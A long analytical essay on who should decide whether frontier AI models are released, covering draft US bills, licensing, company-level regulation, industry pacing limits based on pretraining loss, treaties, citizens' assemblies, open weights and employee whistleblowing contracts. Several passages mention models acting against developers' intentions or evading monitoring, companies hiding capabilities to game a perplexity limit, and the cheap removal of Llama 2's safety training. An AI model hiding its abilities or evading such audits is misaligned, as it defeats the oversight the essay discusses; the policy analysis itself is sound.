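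Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

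Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Yet when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. States also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk, so Hashim concluded that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

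Cimino replied that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that the government must be able to take a model down first and defend the decision afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise the clause on state laws.

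According to Cimino, the draft would leave export controls untouched. The government used those controls against Anthropic in June, so the draft would be a poor way for the company to protect itself from the government, which critics have suggested was its main aim. The FRONTIER Act would give Anthropic more protection against export controls.

Mowshowitz is right about the need for speed, and Anthropic is right that officials can abuse a power to halt models. Together, these concerns support letting an official alone order a halt of perhaps a week or two, which only a court could extend. None of the three texts has quite that design.

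### The case for licensing

All three proposals require the government to find evidence of danger. Under a licensing law, the developer would instead have to show that its model was safe enough before putting it on the market.

Drug regulation shows why it matters who bears the burden of proof. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. She did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects, and nobody could have proved it then, but the law required the company to show that the drug was safe. By the time the defects were linked to thalidomide, thousands of children abroad had been born with damaged limbs, but very few in America. If Kelsey had needed to prove that the drug would cause serious harm before blocking it,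 Americans would have been taking it too.

The FDA's process also begins long before a drug is sold. A company must file its plans before first testing a drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company then tests the drug on larger and larger groups before applying to sell it. The FDA normally aims to decide about ten months after accepting the application, or six if the drug is a priority. The agency can withdraw approval later if patients come to harm.

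An AI version could require permission at each stage of a release. OpenAI would have needed permission before Astra began to work on the company's own code, before it went to selected customers, and before general release. OpenAI gave the first customers access two days after announcing Astra's Critical rating. Even the FDA's 30-day period would have given a regulator four more weeks to object.

China already has a form of licensing, under which companies must pass a security assessment and register many public AI services with the internet regulator. Officials there have mainly been concerned with what chatbots say about politics, so the system is stronger evidence that a government can run AI licensing than that licensing reduces catastrophic risk. It also shows that officials may use licensing for other purposes, such as controlling political speech.

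### What could go wrong with a licence

AI systems would be harder to license than drugs. A drug trial can count how many patients recover and how many fall ill, and the drug stays the same after the trial. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe to release, and developers constantly change their models and safeguards. A regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new licence, and if it required one for every change, it would spend much of its time on minor updates.

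It would also need the same scarce experts as outside auditors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but let the developer launch anyway if the agency ran out of time. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If developers instead had to wait until the agency finished, staff shortages could delay the public's access to new technology.

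American aviation officials dealt with a similar shortage by relying on the manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The plane had passed every required approval despite the fault, but regulators around the world probably saved lives by grounding it within days of the second crash. It did not carry American passengers again for over a year and a half.

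Large companies can comply with expensive rules more easily than small ones, and may even welcome them. A developer with a hundred lawyers can complete an application that a start-up could not afford. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It is harder to stop the biggest companies from shaping the rules, because they know the most about the technology and lawmakers have good reasons to consult them. Anthropic's draft is an example of what a company may suggest when asked.

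Delay also has drawbacks. A ten-month review would have lasted longer than the period in which OpenAI released its models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Some of the lost benefits would involve safety, since organisations use these models to repair their own software. A licence that covered only public release would also leave internal use unchecked while the developer waited. While companies face commercial pressure to release, officials will tend toward refusal because they fear blame. The public blames a regulator for a disaster it allowed and rarely notices the good that a delayed product would have done.

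The most serious objection to licensing is that it gives a government power over its critics. An administration that disliked a developer could claim that its application was incomplete, or hint that approval would come sooner if the company cooperated. Judges can overturn an open refusal, but a company that expects to need approval again soon may prefer not to sue.

Requiring a licence for every frontier model would probably fail for lack of competent staff. A narrower requirement looks more practical. It would cover only models that crossed a published danger threshold, and developers would need the licence before using those models internally. The agency would have a fixed deadline to approve or refuse, and would have to give reasons that a court could review. Astra would have needed a licence under this rule, but most updates would not.

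### Regulating the company instead of each model

Some of these difficulties disappear if a law governs the developer as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The law would cover a company based on its characteristics, such as spending over $1 billion a year on AI research, rather than on how much computing power a particular model used. Officials would look at how the company manages risk, including its security, its internal use of models and its research practices.

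Bank supervisors generally check that a bank has enough capital and competent managers, and can intervene if it doesn't, but they don't approve every loan. An AI supervisor could likewise examine how a developer decides what to release without ruling on each release. This approach suits a fast-moving industry and covers dangers that appear before a release is planned.

A spending threshold is also harder to evade, and spending is a steadier sign of who is working at the frontier. A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so over time more dangerous models might fall outside the law.

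But looking at the company gives only a rough idea of how dangerous its AI is. A small team might produce something hazardous with little money, perhaps by training on a stronger model's outputs, and a rich company might spend billions on harmless products. An overall judgement of a developer also doesn't show whether it should launch a particular model at a particular time. A supervisor whose only power is to shut down the whole company will hesitate to use it.

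Most recent proposals therefore combine the two. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework would apply to models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The FRONTIER Act uses company size to determine which developers need a licensed verifier, which must assess their governance and internal use at least every six months. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who may then suspend the particular model. The bill's best feature is probably that the verifier watches the company all year, so the Secretary wouldn't have to investigate from scratch in an emergency.

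### When the government wants what the developer refuses

A government may also want a developer to allow more uses of its models. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply it.

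Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. OpenAI signed the kind of deal Anthropic had resisted, according to TechYes, and Anthropic sued.

The first court rulings differed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures as probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that month that one department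 was treating the company as too dangerous for government use while another was treating its models as too dangerous for foreigners.

Hegseth reasonably argued that in a democracy, elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander can't depend on a supplier that might object halfway through an operation. This justifies buying from someone else, which the department was free to do, but not applying a label that could drive away Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic's position also had a weakness, because a few unelected executives were deciding what the military could do with an important technology.

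It would be better for Congress to set such limits. TechYes reported that Senator Adam Schiff had begun work on a bill to write Anthropic's two restrictions into law, and Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced one to limit the Defense Department's use of AI for mass surveillance. A statute would bind every supplier, so the department could not avoid a restriction by changing contractors, as it did when it turned to OpenAI.

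The dispute also bears on who should have the power to stop releases. The same administration bought AI models, punished a supplier for its terms and decided who could use that supplier's latest product. An official with all three roles can use one to get what they want in another, for example by lifting a safety order once a company accepts a military contract. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and court review would make such a bargain riskier, but they would not have prevented the supply-chain designation, which was unrelated to catastrophic risk. A law that lets officials forbid a release would be safer if it also barred them from using that power to obtain anything else from the developer.

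## Can rival companies, groups of states or the public share the decision?

A developer that holds back a dangerous model protects people only until another developer releases one that can do the same things. A national law has a similar weakness if the second developer is abroad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had introduced o1 four months earlier and kept its weights private, but that did little to limit access to such capabilities once anyone could download R1.

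### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in fluent English. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations, so it published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the training code. It released two medium-sized versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

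OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 contained most of what other researchers needed to build their own copies. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained one and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, that nobody had yet published a full-sized version, and that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published one. They put the cost of training at about $50,000 and argued that there was little point in withholding a model that others could copy so cheaply.

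The coordination consisted mostly of conversations. OpenAI shared the full model with four research groups under a legal agreement, and a few other laboratories staged their own releases similarly. But Gokaslan and Cohen were not bound by any agreement, and OpenAI seems to have known about the replications mainly because people chose to mention them. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse, which may be because the delay helped or because the model was never very dangerous.

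A frontier model now costs far more to copy, so fewer groups would have to agree. But those groups are companies with billions of dollars at stake, and a friendly conversation is less likely to change their minds.

### A limit that developers would share

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

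On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would also check each other's safety claims, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

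Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) could exceed people's abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

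The proposal would give rival developers an early say in one another's most important decisions. A limit on training would also cover internal use, because a company can't use a model it hasn't built.

### How perplexity works as a yardstick

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage known as pretraining. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over *N* tokens is

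*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. At 25%, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity 4. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Lower scores are better, so a limit would bar developers from going below a certain score. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99, according to Stanciuc, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. These figures must be losses, because perplexity can't be less than 1. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes them as log-perplexity.

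The measure has two advantages. Pretraining loss has kept tracking progress, while many tests of AI ability have become useless because the best models get nearly everything right, as Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It is also a single number that a developer can calculate before the rest of the training begins. OpenAI made the offer even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, publishing its scores would help competitors see where it stood.

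Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, and on 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did so. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said he was eager to work on shared measures but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His most important objection is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

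Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, the agreement would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. The resulting models could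 then probably build even more capable ones despite the limit.

One company's score is also hard to compare with another's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 125 tokens and the other into 100. Their average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's newest models and GPT-3.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. An outside body could also test every model on the same text, which Larsen and colleagues think would be fairly easy.

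Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent, because a company would only have to make its model look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would become infinite the first time a Z appeared in the test, because it gives Z a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, they would need to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

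Even an honest score doesn't show how dangerous a model is. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The companies would have to choose a limit without knowing what models that exceeded it could do.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's idea of having a company wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop a stronger one. This would address the danger of a developer building successive models in private more directly than perplexity would. But a company can take these measurements only once the model exists, so a limit on loss could still be useful as an early warning.

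A limit on computing power would probably be a worse measure. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

### Who could break the agreement

Any signatory could secretly train a model beyond the limit and use it only for its own research. Customers would never see that model, and they couldn't calculate a pretrained model's score from a finished product anyway. Larsen and colleagues add that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. As unused methods accumulated, the temptation to cheat would grow, because a company that broke the agreement or stole another's methods could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a reasonable third party judges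 compliance, because even a temporary delay gives safety research more time.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would be the best chance of catching a cheat early. They would have access similar to an employee's and could see training as it happened, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but an agreement would need them in every company that signed it.

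Companies that never signed could carry on. This is one reason Amodei calls for legislation in his November essay, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The conflict of interest is real, because a cap would let weaker rivals catch up with the leader but not overtake it, and each company will tend to prefer the measure that hurts it least. That is a good reason to have someone other than the companies set the cap, rather than to go without one.

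Competitors who agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals not to build better products could easily count as one. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Rivals may not be able to defend such an agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

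Agreeing on how to test models is much safer legally than agreeing on how capable they may be. In Kaplan's description of the OpenAI proposal, laboratories would adopt the limits "individually". Companies that independently make the same choice don't break antitrust law, but the more they negotiate beforehand, the harder it is to call the choice independent. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or the government could try the Defense Production Act, which offers an antitrust defence to companies that follow a voluntary agreement the government has approved. Either route would give officials a say in the terms.

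### Agreements among states

Governments can agree to limits without breaking antitrust law, and can impose them on unwilling companies. So far they have agreed to very little. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

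The Paris Call gives no government a vote on another country's releases. It would also be hard to show that a company had broken it, since the company could say that outside testing wasn't appropriate. The alerts could be more useful, because a government that learned how a model had escaped from one company could ask its own developers whether they had the same weakness.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can't compel them, and the UN General Assembly generally can't bind its members either. The Security Council can, but the United States and China each have a veto there. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay, but it doesn't give either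 government the power to refuse a release.

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The AI agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would give countries without a frontier developer some influence over models that could harm them, but countries with developers would have to give up control over an industry they consider vital to their security.

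The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, in which an international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries rather than individual models. Each country would regulate its own companies. Members could refuse to import goods that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country specialised chips. These restrictions would give countries a commercial reason to join, which the Paris Call does not. They would work poorly against a country that had its own chips and a large home market, as China may before long.

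A government could cheat by secretly letting its army or a favoured company exceed the limits. Other countries can find a large data centre from satellite images, its electricity use or purchases of chips, but they can't tell from these what the chips are being used for. Anthropic's success with relatively little training computation makes cheating harder to detect, because a cheat might not need an especially large site.

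The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. An AI treaty would need inspectors and protection for insiders who reveal violations.

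### Asking the public

States represent their citizens only loosely, and few people have voted on AI policy. Some developers have asked the public directly. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited Americans to write rules for a chatbot. The same year, Meta worked with Stanford University to hold a forum on chatbots. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed people about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

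| Company | Participants | Method | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed rules online and voted on them | Trained an experimental model on the results |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Discussed the questions in small groups, with surveys before and after | Published the results |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Judged possible answers to contentious questions | Changed parts of the Model Spec and declined other changes |

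Anthropic's experiment went furthest technically, because it trained a model on principles drawn from the public. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and researchers turned the popular statements into a set of principles that overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The resulting model performed as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude.

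This shows that ordinary people can write principles that work in training. But the results were not binding on any company, and participants were not asked whether a model should be released. They could influence how a chatbot answered questions, while the company still decided who could use it.

Citizens' assemblies could take on the harder question. An organiser chooses people by lot so that they roughly resemble the population, pays them for their time, and lets them question experts before they vote. Belgium held one on AI in 2024 with 60 people. That is too few to measure public opinion well, since a random sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a sample of 1,000. An assembly's advantage is that its members have time to learn about the subject and hear from people who disagree with them.

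They also need a promise that someone will act on the result. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 French citizens to propose climate policies and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They produced 149, and his government later weakened or dropped many of them. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. The government called a referendum, and in 2018 the country voted to remove its constitutional ban. The Irish assembly had no more formal power than the French one, but the referendum was binding.

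The French assembly took about nine months, which is far too long for a decision about one model. An assembly would be better at setting standing conditions, such as how much risk of a serious accident the public will accept or which abilities should require a government licence. It could also consider how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which OpenAI said in its November post that society must decide. If the assembly published its answer and a law required developers to respond publicly, everyone could see when a company ignored it. Without that law, a company could ignore the answer with few consequences.

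### Open weights

A developer can also give up control by publishing a model's weights, which protects against the abuse of power. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer. It couldn't have cut off people who had the weights on their own computers.

The same independence helps people who want to misuse a model. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Developers can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but they have few ways to enforce it. Meta banned military use of its Llama models, but in 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to China's army had adapted one for military intelligence. Reuters could report this because the researchers had published a paper, which a criminal group would be unlikely to do.

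Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should assess marginal risk, the harm that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that most existing studies hadn't measured this. That July, the US government's telecommunications agency similarly recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. Both conclusions were reasonable for the models of 2024 but are less reassuring for a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

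The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights also falls over time, as defenders repair the flaws the model can find and similar models become widely available. A developer could therefore offer a model as a hosted service for several months, watch how people misuse it and then publish the weights. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2, although people could download the Brown graduates' copy sooner than the company had wanted.

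Open weights give users much power over a model but no vote on whether to publish it. The unilateralist's curse is worst for open weights because nobody can reverse the most optimistic developer's decision to publish. If a developer breaks an agreement not to publish, its rivals will know within hours, but people will already have copies. Other kinds of release leave some room to correct an error, so if developers or governments can agree to share only one decision, it should probably be whether to publish the weights of models above a high danger threshold.

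## What do contracts and company policies let employees say?

If a developer secretly trained a model beyond an agreed limit, outsiders would probably first hear of it from an employee. That employee will have signed several contracts with the company, and breaking one could lead to dismissal, a lawsuit or a large financial loss. Developers also have policies that invite staff to raise concerns internally, which affect whether an employee needs to take them outside the company.

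### What employees sign

Almost everyone who joins a frontier developer signs a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI (2026) says its agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. A training method is clearly a trade secret, but it is less clear whether a decision to skip a safety test is one, and an employee may have to pay a lawyer to find out. Many people in that position will say nothing, even if the agreement would have let them speak.

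A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and uses only public information. A former researcher who had signed one could not safely call a published safety report careless. Some of these agreements also forbid people from mentioning that they signed, so the public can't tell whether former employees are quiet because they are content or because an agreement requires it.

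Equity gives employees more to lose by speaking out. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar rights, which employees usually earn, or "vest", over several years. A dismissed employee stops vesting. Shares in a private company have no public market, so employees can generally sell even vested equity only when the company arranges a sale, and the company may decide who can take part. The risk of losing equity can keep employees quiet even when a loss is unlikely. An employee with $2 million of equity who sees a 5% chance of losing it by commenting publicly faces an expected loss of $100,000, with no financial gain.

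Forced arbitration sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearings are usually closed and the rulings hard to appeal, so the evidence may never become public, and employees with the same complaint may not find out about each other. A company can also use arbitration against a critic. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company, in 2025. Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. At a London event later that year, she theatrically sealed her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. The restriction didn't bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller, but she could not answer Meta's attacks on it.

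### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose their vested equity. Documents that Kelsey Piper obtained for Vox showed that OpenAI gave some of them seven days to decide. When one asked for more time to consult a lawyer, the company refused. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from share sales, which could have made their equity worthless in practice even if they kept it.

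Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as AI approached human level. He refused to sign a promise of silence, with equity worth nearly $2 million at stake, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's wealth. Because he hadn't signed, he could confirm publicly that the company had asked him to.

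Vox published its first report on 17 May. Sam Altman replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Vox then reported that Altman had signed company documents in April 2023 that gave it such powers. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but it makes the terms harder to treat as a junior lawyer's mistake.

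On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity. OpenAI reversed course less than a week after the terms became public, although people had been signing them for years. Altman said the company had never carried out its threat to cancel equity, but the threat alone had apparently been enough.

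In July 2024, OpenAI faced a second complaint about its contracts. Insiders alleged that its agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators, Transformer reported. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate, according to The Information. US law protects some reports to regulators whatever a contract says, but an employee who reads only the contract may not know that.

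### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws concentrate on illegal acts and many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

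1. A company will not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise such concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
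4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, but did not promise to adopt the principles. Google declined to comment to The New York Times. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns.

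Google took much longer to act on the first principle. In November 2026, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) cited a Washington Post report that some contracts at Google DeepMind in London barred employees from criticising Google even after they left. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned in October over Google's military work and then spoken publicly despite the clause. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

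A Google executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. Google has also changed its terms for new employees, but the staff who protested want it to delete the clause from existing contracts. Their demand is reasonable because a later executive could withdraw an assurance more easily than a written amendment.

The fourth principle is harder to accept than the other three because it would let an employee decide that the company's own process had failed and then publish its secrets without punishment. The unilateralist's curse applies, since among several thousand employees, the one who most overestimates a danger may be the one who publishes. The letter reduces this risk by asking people to avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and to use an adequate internal process first if there is one. But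 a company would still depend on the judgment of every employee with access to sensitive files.

### What a company may reasonably keep secret

Some information would help criminals or hostile governments. An employee who described exactly how a developer protects its model weights could make them easier to steal. A full account of how to get past a model's safeguards would let readers repeat the attack before the company fixed the flaw. OpenAI cites national security as a reason to forbid staff to reveal trade secrets.

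Companies also have an ordinary commercial interest in secrecy. A developer that has spent heavily to find a better training method will lose much of the benefit if an employee takes it to a rival. But developers have sometimes stretched this argument. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that the laws could expose trade secrets. A law can protect a confidential report to a regulator without allowing anyone to publish a training method.

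Staff also need to be able to disagree candidly. A researcher who fears that a half-formed worry will appear in a newspaper may stop putting worries in writing. That would make internal decisions worse and leave less evidence for auditors.

These are good reasons for confidentiality agreements that cover particular kinds of information and have clear exceptions, but not for non-disparagement agreements, because a former employee who criticises a company using public facts reveals no secret. A company could also let staff say publicly that they raised a serious concern and that managers overruled it, while forbidding them to describe the technical details.

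### Raising a concern inside OpenAI

Most whistleblowers raise concerns with their employer first. About three-quarters of the recipients of the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower awards had initially raised the matter internally, according to the agency's 2021 report to Congress. An internal channel that works well can let a company correct a mistake without anyone having to risk a leak.

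OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long. In a 13-page replacement dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which cover any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers or society. Suppose an engineer believes that the safeguards on a new model are too weak for its planned launch. The policy would have the concern go through these steps:

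1. The engineer raises it in ordinary discussions with colleagues and managers. OpenAI prefers this because safety questions often need a lot of context.
2. If that doesn't work, or feels uncomfortable, the engineer can go to the Compliance team at any time, either directly or through the Integrity Line, a reporting service that allows anonymous reports. Compliance can send questions through the service without learning who the person is.
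3. Compliance reviews the concern with experts in the subject. They ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.
4. If Compliance and the experts are satisfied with how the decision is being made, they can close the matter. Otherwise they may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.
5. Compliance tells the engineer when the review is over.

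The third step limits what this process can achieve, because the reviewers don't have to decide whether the safeguards are too weak. If the proper executives have seen the evidence and chosen to launch anyway, Compliance can conclude that the process worked. OpenAI says that the review is not a formal investigation and that some employees will be dissatisfied with the result. This division of labour is defensible, since a compliance officer shouldn't overrule a safety expert on a technical question. But an engineer who objects to the executives' judgment needs someone above the executives to consider the objection, and under the policy, the matter goes to the board committee only "as appropriate".

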